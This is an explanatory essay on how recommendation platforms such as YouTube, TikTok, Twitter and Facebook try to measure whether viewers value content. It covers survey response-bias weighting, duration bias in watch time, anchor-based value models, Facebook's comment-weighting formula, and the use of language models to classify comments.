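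YouTube checks its model by comparing the model's predictions with survey answers kept out of the training data. This would expose a model that had only memorised its examples. But the held-back answers also come from people who chose to respond, so a model could do well on this test and still be wrong about viewers who didn't respond.

### Weighting answers by how likely they were

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied a large recommender at Google where people responded to roughly 2% of surveys. It found that more satisfied people were more likely to respond. This causes response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. A model trained on such answers will tend to overestimate satisfaction.

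Inverse propensity weighting corrects for who answers by giving each answer a weight of one divided by the probability of getting it. Each answer therefore stands for 50 people where one person in 50 answers, and for 100 where one in 100 does.

Suppose 100,000 viewers see a survey and half of them are satisfied. Satisfied viewers answer at a rate of 2% and the others at 1%. (The figures here and in the variations below are illustrative.) The platform receives 1,000 satisfied answers and 500 dissatisfied ones, so the raw share of satisfied viewers is 67%. Weighting each satisfied answer by 50 and each dissatisfied answer by 100 gives 50,000 viewers in each group, so the weighted share is 50%, the true share.

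More generally, let sᵢ be 1 if viewer *i* is satisfied and 0 if not, let rᵢ be 1 if she answers and 0 if not, and let eᵢ be the probability that she answers. The weighted estimate is

Ŝ = Σ (rᵢ sᵢ / eᵢ) / Σ (rᵢ / eᵢ).

Each viewer enters the sums with probability eᵢ and, when she does, with a weight of 1/eᵢ. On average she therefore counts exactly once, as she would if everyone had answered. The same weights work for training a model. Instead of minimising the plain sum of its errors over the answered surveys, the designers minimise

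L = Σ (1/eᵢ) · ℓ(sᵢ, ŝᵢ),

where ŝᵢ is the prediction and ℓ measures how far it is from the answer. Mistakes about people who seldom answer then cost the model more.

The platform doesn't know eᵢ, so it has to predict that too. It has far more data for this, because it knows whether each survey was answered. Christakopoulou and colleagues built a single neural network with two outputs, one for satisfaction and one for the chance of a response. Since unanswered surveys outnumbered answered ones by about fifty to one, they trained the second output on equal numbers of each and rescaled its predictions to fit the true response rate.

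Very small response probabilities can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the platform surveys another 100,000 viewers, of whom only one in 10,000 responds. Their ten answers would carry as much weight as the other 1,500 put together, so the estimate would depend largely on what ten people happened to think. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective number of answers, (Σw)²/Σw², where *w* is the weight of each answer. It is about 1,333 for the original survey, and adding the ten new answers cuts it to about 40.

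The usual fix is to clip the probabilities, which *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes as a trade-off between bias and variance. The designers choose a floor τ and treat any probability below it as τ. The correction applies in full when τ is 0 and disappears when τ is 1, because every answer then has the same weight. Christakopoulou and colleagues kept the weights within the range set by the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response probability, and accepted that some bias would remain.

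The weighted model made smaller errors for people who were unlikely to respond, and did no worse for people who were likely to. In a live experiment, unsatisfying engagement fell in almost every group of users. It fell most among those with the lowest response rates and rose slightly among those with the highest. We would expect this if the earlier model had favoured people who regularly answer surveys over everyone else.

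TikTok has used the same correction. *Unified Survey Modeling to Limit Negative User Experiences in Recommendation Systems* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, RecSys 2025) describes the work, though the figures here come from the earlier version, *USM*. One model predicts whether a user would report disliking a video or objecting to it for a particular reason. A second predicts whether she would submit the survey at all, and one of its most important inputs is the number of surveys she has submitted before.

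Yu and colleagues measured how often the first model scored a video that a user had disliked above one that a user hadn't, where guessing would score 0.5. Weighting raised this figure from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 in the quarter of cases where a response was least likely. The size of the predictions improved less. In those cases, the unweighted model predicted about a quarter as many complaints about sexual content as users made, and the weighted model predicted just over half as many.

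In live tests of the weighting, the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%, and the share that complained of sexual content fell by 1.44%. After TikTok launched the whole survey system, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The last two figures are useful because they don't depend on who answers surveys. Any user can report or dislike a video at any time, though the figures still depend on who chooses to do so.

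### When weighting fails

The correction is harder than the example with 100,000 viewers suggested. To use weights of 50 and 100, the platform had to know that satisfied viewers answer twice as often as the others, but it doesn't know which of the 98,500 silent viewers were satisfied. It can only estimate response rates for groups it can tell apart, such as people who finished the video and people who left early. In the table, the true share of satisfied viewers is always 50%, and only the link between finishing and satisfaction changes.

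| Link between finishing and satisfaction | Estimated response rates | Weighted share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| All satisfied viewers finish, and no others do | 2% and 1% | 50% |
| 80% of satisfied viewers finish, and 20% of the others | 1.8% and 1.2% | 61% |
| No link | 1.5% for both groups | 67% |

In the last row, the weighting has no effect. The platform wouldn't notice the problem, because its logs would correctly show a 1.5% response rate in both groups. The method requires that, among people the platform can't tell apart, whether someone answers is unrelated to how satisfied they are. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) discusses the same kind of weighting as a way to correct for which items people get to see, and points out that the corresponding assumption is untestable.

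Real systems probably fall somewhere near the middle row. Platforms know a good deal about who habitually answers. Bakhshi and colleagues, for example, weighted their respondents by age, region, activity and time on the platform until they were within a tenth of a standard deviation of the target group on each measure. These measures describe the viewer but not her reaction to the video she has just seen. A platform can't tell from her age and habits that a video annoyed her so much that she closed the app instead of answering.

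More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) lists "doubly robust" estimation among the improvements on simple weighting. It starts from a model's prediction for each person and adds a weighted correction wherever there is an answer:

ŝᵢ + (rᵢ / eᵢ)(sᵢ − ŝᵢ).

The average of this quantity is right if either the predictions or the response probabilities are right. But both depend on the same observed information, so both can be wrong together. In the last row of the table, a model trained on the 1,500 answers would predict 67% for everyone, the corrections would cancel out, and the estimate would stay at 67%.

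The other remedy on that list, a small unbiased dataset, does address the cause. A platform could choose 1,000 viewers at random and pay them enough that 900 answer. If 450 of those are satisfied, the share among all 1,000 must lie between 45% and 55%, whatever the missing 100 think. With the original 1,500 answers from 100,000 people, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 99.5%. Paid viewers may answer carelessly to collect the money, or too favourably because they feel obliged. Still, the platform could learn more about the bias from a thousand paid answers than from millions of unpaid ones.

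Response bias can also distort experiments. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that randomly assigning users to two versions of a product doesn't remove the bias, because people in each version still choose whether to answer. Suppose an old and a new design each satisfy half of their viewers, and 2% of satisfied viewers answer the survey under both. If the new design lowers the response rate among dissatisfied viewers from 1% to 0.5%, the raw share of satisfied answers rises from 67% to 80%, and the company may wrongly conclude that the new design satisfies more viewers.

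Weighting also assumes that the answers reflect what viewers think. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may respond at random. An answer from someone who taps any button to dismiss the question counts as much as a considered one, and counts for more if that person seldom responds.

### What an honest answer leaves out

Even if every viewer answered every survey carefully and honestly, the answers would leave out any effect that a viewer hadn't noticed or hadn't connected with the video. The man with the sore back, for example, wouldn't report that the three stretches had harmed him by keeping him from seeing his doctor.

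Satisfaction surveys can miss the harm when a video misleads someone, because false beliefs feel the same as true ones to the person who holds them. YouTube says that, according to its surveys, only a very small portion of viewers find "borderline" content satisfying, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, such as claims that the moon landing was faked. That is reassuring about most viewers, but the satisfied few probably include those the videos convinced.

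Some effects come from a whole session rather than a single video. A viewer may watch twenty short clips in bed, honestly rate each one highly, and be tired all the next day. Bakhshi and colleagues note that their question covers one recommendation at a time and misses the rest of the session. Viewers also can't compare a video with ones the platform didn't show them. Someone who gives four stars to a decent lesson on the past tense may not know that a much better one was available, but the platform has to choose which of the two to rank higher.

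Li and colleagues checked whether Kuaishou's survey answers were valid. When people said they were satisfied with a video, their other behaviour towards it was more positive than their own average, and when they said they were dissatisfied, it was less positive. This is good evidence that most people don't tap at random. It is weaker evidence of anything more, because a video that makes a false promise can get both likes and satisfied answers. To learn more, the platform would have to ask about something other than the video, such as what the man now believes about back pain, or whether his back is any better a month later.

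## Reading watch time, likes and skips

Survey answers cover so few views that platforms mostly have to judge a recommendation by the viewer's behaviour, but the same behaviour can have very different causes. Someone who finishes a two-minute video on the Spanish past tense may have enjoyed it, or may have been too tired to swipe it away. Someone who leaves after eight seconds may have been bored, may already have heard the verb ending she needed, or may have been looking for a different video without disliking this one.

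Chang and colleagues call the difference between such behaviour and the preference behind it the "measurement gap". They consider the problem especially serious in short-video feeds, where each video starts without the viewer choosing it. When viewers have to pick a video first, a long view at least follows a decision to watch.

### How a video's length distorts watch time

Suppose people typically watch 12 seconds of a 15-second video and 48 seconds of a two-minute one. A viewer watches one of each for exactly the typical time, so nothing in her behaviour suggests that she preferred either. (These figures are illustrative.)

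| | 15-second video | Two-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Time she watched | 12 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Completion ratio: share of the video she watched | 80% | 40% |
| Her time divided by the typical time | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Raw watch time makes the longer video look four times as good, and the completion ratio makes the shorter one look twice as good. Researchers call this duration bias. Even if she had watched 60 seconds of the longer video, a quarter more than usual, its completion ratio would have been only 50%.

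Comparing her with other people who watched videos of the same length removes both distortions, but it has two weaknesses. A 15-second video ends before a keen viewer can show how keen she is. Chang and colleagues mention earlier attempts to estimate how long such a viewer would have watched if the video hadn't ended. The comparison also works only if length is unrelated to quality. If two-minute lessons really are more useful than 15-second ones, dividing by the typical watch time removes that difference too.

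### Google's model for YouTube Shorts

Chang and colleagues at Google presented a fuller version of this comparison at RecSys in September 2026. Before a video plays, their Factorized Latent Value Model estimates how well it matches a particular viewer by separating expected behaviour from behaviour that needs further explanation.

The first part of the model is a baseline, a small neural network that predicts each behaviour, such as finishing the video or pressing "like". It uses only the video's duration, the viewer's general habits and the context of the session. It has no information about whether the video suits the viewer, so its predictions reflect how this person usually responds to videos of this length.

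A second network, the encoder, sees everything the platform knows before the video plays. It summarises the match between viewer and video in a few numbers, the latent factors, which then adjust the baseline's predictions. For behaviour *k*, the model calculates

ℓₖ = bₖ + δₖ,

where bₖ is the baseline's prediction and δₖ is the adjustment. All three quantities are log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), so an adjustment of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

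Suppose the baseline gives a viewer an 80% chance of finishing a 15-second video and a 20% chance of finishing a two-minute one, and the model adds 1 to the log-odds of each. Her predicted chances rise to 92% and 40%. She is still much more likely to finish the short video, but the model treats the two as equally good matches because their adjustments are the same.

This works only if the encoder doesn't relearn the effect of length, which it could because it also sees the duration. The designers therefore train the baseline separately and prevent the rest of the model from changing it. The encoder then reduces its errors mainly by predicting what the baseline missed. The separation seems to have worked for watch time. On YouTube Shorts, predicted watch time rose with a video's length, while the part of the score that reflects consumption stayed roughly flat.

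### Consumption, response and valence

The encoder has three latent factors. Consumption reflects how much of the video the viewer is likely to watch, active response reflects how likely she is to react to it, and valence reflects whether the reaction would be positive or negative. Chang and colleagues give the example of three people who watch a long video to the end. One scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike". All three consumed the same amount, but only the last two responded, and their responses differ in valence.

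During training, the model learns the consumption factor from watch time and completion, and learns active response and valence together from explicit feedback, including survey answers. The designers fix these connections in advance because the encoder could otherwise mix the factors or reverse their signs and predict just as well. They trained the model from scratch three times, and each time liked videos and videos that drew explicit negative feedback differed most on valence, by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations.

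YouTube's ranking score uses two of the factors, consumption (*c*) and valence (*s*). It converts consumption to ln(1 + e^c), which is always positive, and valence to 1/(1 + e^−s), which lies between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues don't publish the formula that combines the two. They leave out active response because a high chance that a viewer will react isn't evidence that the viewer will be pleased.

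They compared the model's predictions with those of the system YouTube was already using. The measure in the last three rows is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the model ranks views that led to a behaviour above views that didn't.

| | Existing system | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in watch time (lower is better) | 24.47 | 23.35 |
| Likes | 0.2522 | 0.3190 |
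| Dislikes | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |
| Completion | 0.6898 | 0.6722 |

The new model predicts likes much better than the existing system does, and completion slightly worse. Chang and colleagues attribute the loss to the existing system relying on people's tendency to finish short videos more often, and report that the new model does better on videos longer than a minute. That can't be the whole explanation, because the new model's prediction of completion includes the baseline, which also uses video length.

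The gain for likes is more informative. The baseline alone scored 0.1860 and the latent factors alone 0.0715, but together they reached 0.3190. A viewer's habits and the circumstances therefore predicted likes better than the model's estimate of the match did. This supports correcting for habit before treating a like as evidence of preference.

In a 14-day A/B test, the model raised what Chang and colleagues call YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, with no notable change in the measures the company monitors for unwanted side effects. They don't define the metric. It could be based on surveys, likes or some form of watch time, and the result would mean something different in each case. They say in a footnote that "value" in their paper means whatever the observed signals imperfectly measure, not long-term value to the user. By that definition, a video promoting a false cure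 for back pain would correctly get a high score for a viewer who would enjoy and like it.

### Tying value to one clear signal

In an earlier study, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) defined value more openly. They studied Twitter notifications that recommended tweets, and treated value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. They then chose an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value they were willing to assume. Their anchor was pressing "See less often", which they assumed nobody does to a notification they value.

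A simple version with illustrative figures shows how one rare signal can give meaning to all the others. Suppose people value half of all notifications and press "See less often" on 1%. All of those presses must fall on the half that people don't value, where the rate is therefore 2%. If the rate is only 0.2% among notifications that people retweeted, a tenth of these were unwanted and people valued the other 90%. In general, for any behaviour *b*,

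P(V = 0 | b) = P(A = 1 | b) / P(A = 1 | V = 0, b),

where A is 1 if the user pressed the anchor. The simple version assumes that the denominator is 2% whatever else the user did.

That assumption fails for clicks. People often click on a notification to find out what it is before they ask to see less of it, so the rate of such requests among clicked notifications might be 3%. Dividing by 2% would imply that 150% of them were unwanted. When Milli and colleagues tried a model that ignored such links between behaviours, almost all its estimates were negative probabilities.

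Their full model lets the rate of "See less often" depend on whether the user had clicked on or opened the notification. To estimate how often people click on things they don't value, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people click on 15% of the random notifications and 20% of the chosen ones, then unwanted notifications account for 7.5 of every 20 clicks on the chosen ones, or 37.5%. The rate of "See less often" is 3% among all clicks on the chosen ones, so among the unwanted clicks it is 3% divided by 0.375, or 8%. Retweeting follows a click, so the 8% rate also applies to unwanted notifications that people retweet, and the estimated share of retweeted notifications that people valued rises from 90% to 97.5%.

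The full model, fitted to three days of Twitter data, estimated the probability of value at 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video, 0.84 after following a link and 0.93 after a reply. In the same model, a long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.91), but much weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (0.64). A fixed weight for time spent would not capture this difference.

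The method rests on several assumptions besides the one that gives the anchor its meaning. Pressing the anchor must provide information about value whatever else the user did. It must also come last, so that it doesn't influence her other behaviour, and once she has pressed it, her earlier clicks must provide no further information about value. The comparison with random notifications is even rougher because, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people might click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value.

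Positive anchors are harder to find. Milli and colleagues rejected favouriting a tweet because people also do it to bookmark something or to end a conversation. But a negative anchor has a weakness too, as the figure for replies illustrates. Milli and colleagues note that people sometimes reply because they are angry. Someone who enjoys a quarrel is unlikely to ask for fewer of them, so the model will count the angry reply as strong evidence of value. In practice, "value" here is close to "something the user wouldn't ask to see less of", a much weaker standard than benefit.

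They also deliberately reported no engagement figures, because a rise in engagement couldn't show that they had measured something other than engagement. Instead, they checked that the ranking of behaviours was plausible and suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers as a further test. Their paper therefore explains what value means in the model but doesn't show whether using the model helped anyone. The YouTube model was tested live, but nobody outside the company knows what improved.

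Giving V only two values also means that indifference and annoyance both count as zero. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues' *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* tested a system that had to work out what users' feedback meant. A version with only two states failed because it looked for reactions that stood out from the usual indifference, and strong dislike stands out as much as strong enjoyment. In simulations, it swung between pleasing people and annoying them. On data from a large image recommender, it increased dislikes by an estimated 34% over the company's own design. With a three-state version that treated dislikes as definitely negative, the estimated increase was 7%, with a margin of error that included zero. Even a few explicit complaints can therefore help a system interpret a much larger number of silent skips.

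### What the viewer came for

Knowing why someone opened the site should also make their behaviour easier to interpret. A person who plays several trailers and no film may have failed to find anything, or may have been choosing a film for the family to watch that evening. Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke tested this in *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* on Videoland, a Dutch streaming service with just over a million users. In a survey, 2,632 people said both how happy they were with the homepage that day and why they were using it.

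The researchers divided the reasons into two groups. "Decisive" viewers came for something specific, such as the next episode of a series, and "explorative" viewers wanted help choosing. Most kinds of decisive viewer were less satisfied the more they searched. People browsing for a genre were also less happy when they had to search, but they were content to spend time reading descriptions of series. A platform that counted all activity on the page as interest would misread many of these visits.

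However, adding people's reasons for coming did little to improve the models' predictions. It made no clear difference to identifying satisfied users. For the least satisfied users, who gave one out of five, it raised the simplest model's accuracy from 87% to 92% but lowered the share of them that the model found from 26% to 20%. Such users are rare, so a model can be accurate by seldom predicting that anyone is unhappy. In a more flexible model, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and the share found rose from 38% to 40%, but the second change is well within the variation between repeated tests.

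The study also measured satisfaction with a homepage after seven seconds, not whether a film was worth watching. The survey itself may have changed what people did. Those who saw a list of reasons that included adding to a watchlist bookmarked three times as many titles per session as users in general, perhaps because they learned from the list that the feature existed.

### Clicks that turn into wasted time

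People don't always leave as soon as they lose interest. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use "hesitation" for being unsure whether a recommendation is interesting, and "tolerance" for spending time, out of curiosity, on an item that turns out to be unwanted. In a survey of 5,556 people recruited through a Chinese community for software developers, 94% said they had hesitated over recommendations. In a second survey, 59% of 2,879 people said they felt frustrated, or felt they had wasted their time, after spending a while on something that turned out not to interest them.

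Zou and colleagues then changed how a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users trained its ranking model. The service had treated every click as a success. Under the new rule, a click counted fully only if the viewer watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. Two of the tests treated all other clicks as if the viewer hadn't clicked, while the other two still counted them as successes but gave them less weight the further the viewer fell below their average. Each test gave the new ranking to 80,000 people for seven days.

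| How the model treated short views | Change in next-day return | Change in total time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, first test | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| As failures, second test | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| As weak successes, first test | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| As weak successes, second test | +0.58% | −1.77% |

More people came back the next day in all four tests, although in three people spent less time on the platform. Zou and colleagues suggest that viewers would have wasted the lost time. If so, a platform that judged the change by watch time would have rejected an improvement.

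The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The daily results varied widely, from −1.82% to +2.70% in one test, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The return rate was higher than in the control group on 21 of 28 test days, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Returning is also a form of engagement, and Zou and colleagues note that people may come back out of habit.

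Duration bias could also explain the fall in total time. The new rule compares each view with the viewer's average completion ratio, which corrects for her habits but not for video length. Since people usually watch a smaller share of long videos, the rule will label more of those views as tolerance, and the model may simply have learned to recommend shorter videos. The rule would also penalise a physiotherapist's video if it answered the viewer's question in the first ninety seconds and she then stopped watching.

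### "Not interested" and "dislike"

A viewer can remove some of the ambiguity by telling the platform that she doesn't want a recommendation, if the platform acts on it. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested this in August 2022 with 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics. That topic then made up 20% to 37% of its homepage recommendations. The account then tried up to 40 times to get rid of the topic, using the same method each time.

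| Method | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Pressing "Not interested" on a recommendation | −88% |
| Deleting videos from the watch history | −77% |
| Pressing "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Disliking videos it had already watched | −45% |
| Watching neutral news instead | −38% |
| Opening recommended videos and disliking them | −30% |
| Only refreshing the page | +32% |

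Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced a statistically significant fall in recommendations for all four topics. "Not interested" reduced recommendations on the topic as a whole, while "Don't recommend channel" removed the channels the account had named but left similar ones. Each form of disliking had a statistically significant effect for only two topics.

None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations that appear beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues suspect that these depend more on the video being watched than on the user's past activity. Someone who has cleared a topic from her homepage may therefore see it recommended again as soon as she opens a video about it.

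The experiment was small, with five accounts for each combination of topic and method, and YouTube may have changed its system since 2022. Few real people would press a button as persistently as the automated accounts did. Still, the results show that at least one control substantially changes what YouTube recommends.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed US adults and estimated that 44% of those who use YouTube were unaware of "Not interested", while 94% knew of the "dislike" button. Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. Only 38% had used "dislike" for this, so a dislike is probably more often a comment on the video than a request to see fewer like it.

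This affects how a model should treat the absence of a complaint. A viewer who has never pressed "Not interested" may be happy with her recommendations, or may never have opened the menu that contains the button. It is also a problem for the anchor method if viewers who know about the button differ in other ways from those who don't. If regular commenters are more likely to have found it, for example, they would press it more often than other viewers on videos they didn't want, and the model would wrongly treat a comment as evidence that the viewer values the video less.

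## Reading comments

Viewers can explain their reactions in their own words in comments. A platform can count comments, treating them as engagement, like clicks or minutes watched, or it can read them for evidence that viewers were satisfied or learned something. Counting is much easier, and Facebook relied on it in the best-documented attempt to use comments as a sign of value.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

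In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked its News Feed, the site's main stream of posts. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He wanted the feed to encourage exchanges between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

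Facebook's new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave a post points for the responses it attracted. The leaked documents include these weights:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz explains in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the comment's points by a number based on how close the commenter and poster were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult and a five-word thank-you from strangers therefore each earned a post 9 points.

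The company had some evidence for its weights. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and it ran experiments measuring how many more posts people wrote after getting extra likes or comments. But this evidence was about exchanging feedback, and didn't show whether someone who only read a post was glad to have seen it.

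Some benefits followed. According to one internal memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the decline in comments slowed. But in repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading furthest. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly.

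A Facebook researcher found in November 2018 that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments. The pattern also held for 13 other publishers. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had become more negative in response to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

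These documents don't establish that the comments caused the clicks, since a controversial subject can attract both, and a party that has turned nasty has a reason to blame an algorithm. *Social Media Comments* (Donati and Song, 2026) provides better evidence of causation. Donati and Song showed sponsored posts from a racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users, who were randomly assigned to see the posts with no comments, supportive comments, opposing comments or one of each. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 45% and clicks on the link by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect.

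In a companion experiment with around 5,000 people, opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.5%. The same comments made people engage more with a post but support its cause less, though a smaller donation isn't necessarily a loss to the viewer. Comments of either kind also kept people looking at the post for almost 30 seconds longer. A platform that treated this extra time as interest in the post would partly be measuring interest in the comments.

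Responding to the criticism, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team working on the problem.

In spring 2020, Facebook also changed its formula for posts about health and civic matters. It stopped rewarding the comments and shares it expected a post to attract as people passed it on. According to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts that drew the "angry" emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company had already cut the weight of an angry reaction from five likes to four. It later cut it to one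 and a half, and in September 2020 to zero. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before.

In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments. A comment that said only "yes" or "." had counted as much as 15 likes, and people had posted such comments to push items up the feed. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

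During the debate over the emoji, some employees pointed out that protests against corrupt regimes may depend on posts that make people angry. Giving the emoji no weight treats anger at a post the same as anger at what the post reports. A platform can often tell the two apart by reading the comments.

### Working out what a comment means

A person or program reading a comment should first decide whether it is about the video, the video's subject, another commenter or something else. Many comments contain nothing useful about what the video presents. *The Potential of Using Vision Videos for CrowdRE* (2021) examined 4,400 comments on a video that proposed a new system and classed only 764 (17%) as relevant feedback on the proposal.

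Sometimes a comment's text isn't enough to classify it. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) used a language model to identify whom rude political comments were attacking, and allowed it to answer "Unclear". The model could use information about the video to work out who "he" or "they" meant, but only when the evidence was strong. Without an "Unclear" option, a reader has to guess, and those guesses are recorded in the same way as answers the text supports.

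The commenter's attitude towards the subject of her comment also has to be recorded, separately from her attitude to the video, because someone can be furious with a company and grateful to the person whose video exposed it.

The last step is to look for signs of benefit, such as a question answered, a method tried or a mistaken belief corrected. *Exploring the relationship between surface features and explaining quality* (2022) sorted the comments under 60 explanatory videos into categories, one of which covered how viewers had used a video, for example to revise for a test. Other signs are harder to interpret. In *Exploring the Influence of Online Videos on Parents or Caregivers of Children* (2024), parents thanked the makers of videos about developmental delays and asked them to explain the topic further. Such a request may mean that the viewer learned enough to want more, or that they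 didn't understand the video.

The three comments below are invented.

| Video | Comment | What it is about | Attitude to the video | Sign of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exposé of a company that sold faulty heaters | "Disgusting. They knew and kept selling them. Ours is the same model, so I've unplugged it." | The company | Not stated, probably favourable | She acted on the warning |
| Three stretches that cure back pain | "Best back video I've ever seen!! Starting tomorrow." | The video | Favourable | None yet, only an intention |
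| A lesson on the Spanish past tense | "No, you're wrong. 'Fui' can also mean 'I was'. She explains it at 4:10." | Another commenter | Probably favourable | She can apply the lesson, though she may have known this already |

Facebook's 2018 formula would have counted all three as significant comments. A program that only judged whether the words were positive or negative would rate the comment about the stretches highest and might classify the other two as complaints. Yet the angry comment about the heaters is the best evidence of benefit in the table, because the viewer describes something she did as a result of watching. Even so, it shows only that she believed the exposé, and if the exposé was wrong, she may be going without heat unnecessarily.

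### Language models as readers

A large platform has too many comments for people to read, so recent studies use language models. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Facts*, had three models label YouTube comments about new films and songs by sentiment and topic, and kept the majority label. Three people then labelled 1,000 of the comments, and 95% of the models' labels matched theirs.

That figure is higher than a platform should expect in practice. The researchers discarded comments that covered several topics or on which the models reached no majority, and those are probably the hard ones to classify. The task was also to judge attitudes towards the film, although many of the comments appeared under trailers. Someone who writes "This looks terrible" may have found the trailer useful because it helped her decide not to buy a ticket.

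Guo and colleagues also gave models 50 comments at a time and asked them to estimate the share in each category. The best model assigned about 7 percentage points of the total to the wrong categories when it estimated sentiment or topic alone, and about 15 when it estimated combinations of the two, such as praise for the acting. Models given only a description of the film or song, without the comments, also did better than chance, so a plausible estimate is weak evidence that a model has read the comments properly.

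A model's accuracy in labelling comments varies with what it has to find. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compared labels from a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, with human labels on 100 comments. They matched in 94% of comments for non-literal language, 86% for the writer's beliefs and 81% for emotions. The small model's emotion labels matched those of a larger model from the same family 92% of the time, so checking one model against another can make the labels look more reliable than they are.

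Signs of benefit are also hard to count because they are likely to be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of comments describe trying a method from the video, and that a model correctly classifies 95% of the comments that do and 95% of those that don't. Among 10,000 comments, it will find 95 of the 100 genuine cases but also wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one flagged comment in six will be genuine. A platform would need people to check a sample of the flagged comments before it relied on the total.

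Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. For *Who Shapes Brazil's Vaccine Debate?* (2026), students labelled the stance of YouTube comments without any information about the video. Their agreement was 0.69, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 short statements as supporting a position, opposing it or neutral, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. In 94% of comparisons, a language model came at least as close to the other raters' consensus as an individual rater did. The model did well by that measure, but a single short comment is often ambiguous whoever reads it.

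These studies all test whether a model interprets a comment as other readers do, not whether the commenter was satisfied with the video. No published study appears to have compared a model's interpretation of comments with the same viewers' answers to a satisfaction survey. *Comment Staytime Prediction with LLM-enhanced Comment Understanding* (Zhang, 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou that uses a language model to interpret comments, but its purpose is to predict how long people will spend reading and writing them, which is a form of engagement.

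A platform could run the missing study fairly easily. Facebook (2020) has already asked people who commented on public posts whether they meant to share or seek facts or opinions, and asked people who replied to comments what they thought the comment was meant to do. A video platform could instead ask commenters whether the video was worth their time, and ask them a month later whether it had helped. It could then calculate how often commenters said they were satisfied when a model had classified their comments as satisfied. People who leave angry comments under exposés would be particularly useful to survey.

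### Who comments, and what they see first

Even if every comment were interpreted correctly, the results would describe only the people who comment. Before their main experiment, Donati and Song showed posts about racial justice to about 131,000 Facebook users and received about 1,500 direct comments, roughly one for every 90 people. There were 1.8 comments from men per 100 men reached, compared with 0.5 from women per 100 women reached. Women were more likely than men to respond with an emoji or a like.

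The comments were also a misleading measure of how people responded. In conservative areas, fewer than a quarter of the comments supported the posts, while more than nine in ten reactions were likes, hearts or other supportive emojis. People who objected were more inclined to write than people who approved, who mostly pressed a button. A platform could weight comments by gender to correct for the difference between men and women, as it does for response bias in surveys, but this wouldn't account for supporters of either sex who didn't comment. Facebook had chosen to show these posts to people who were likely to engage, so comments may be even rarer among ordinary viewers.

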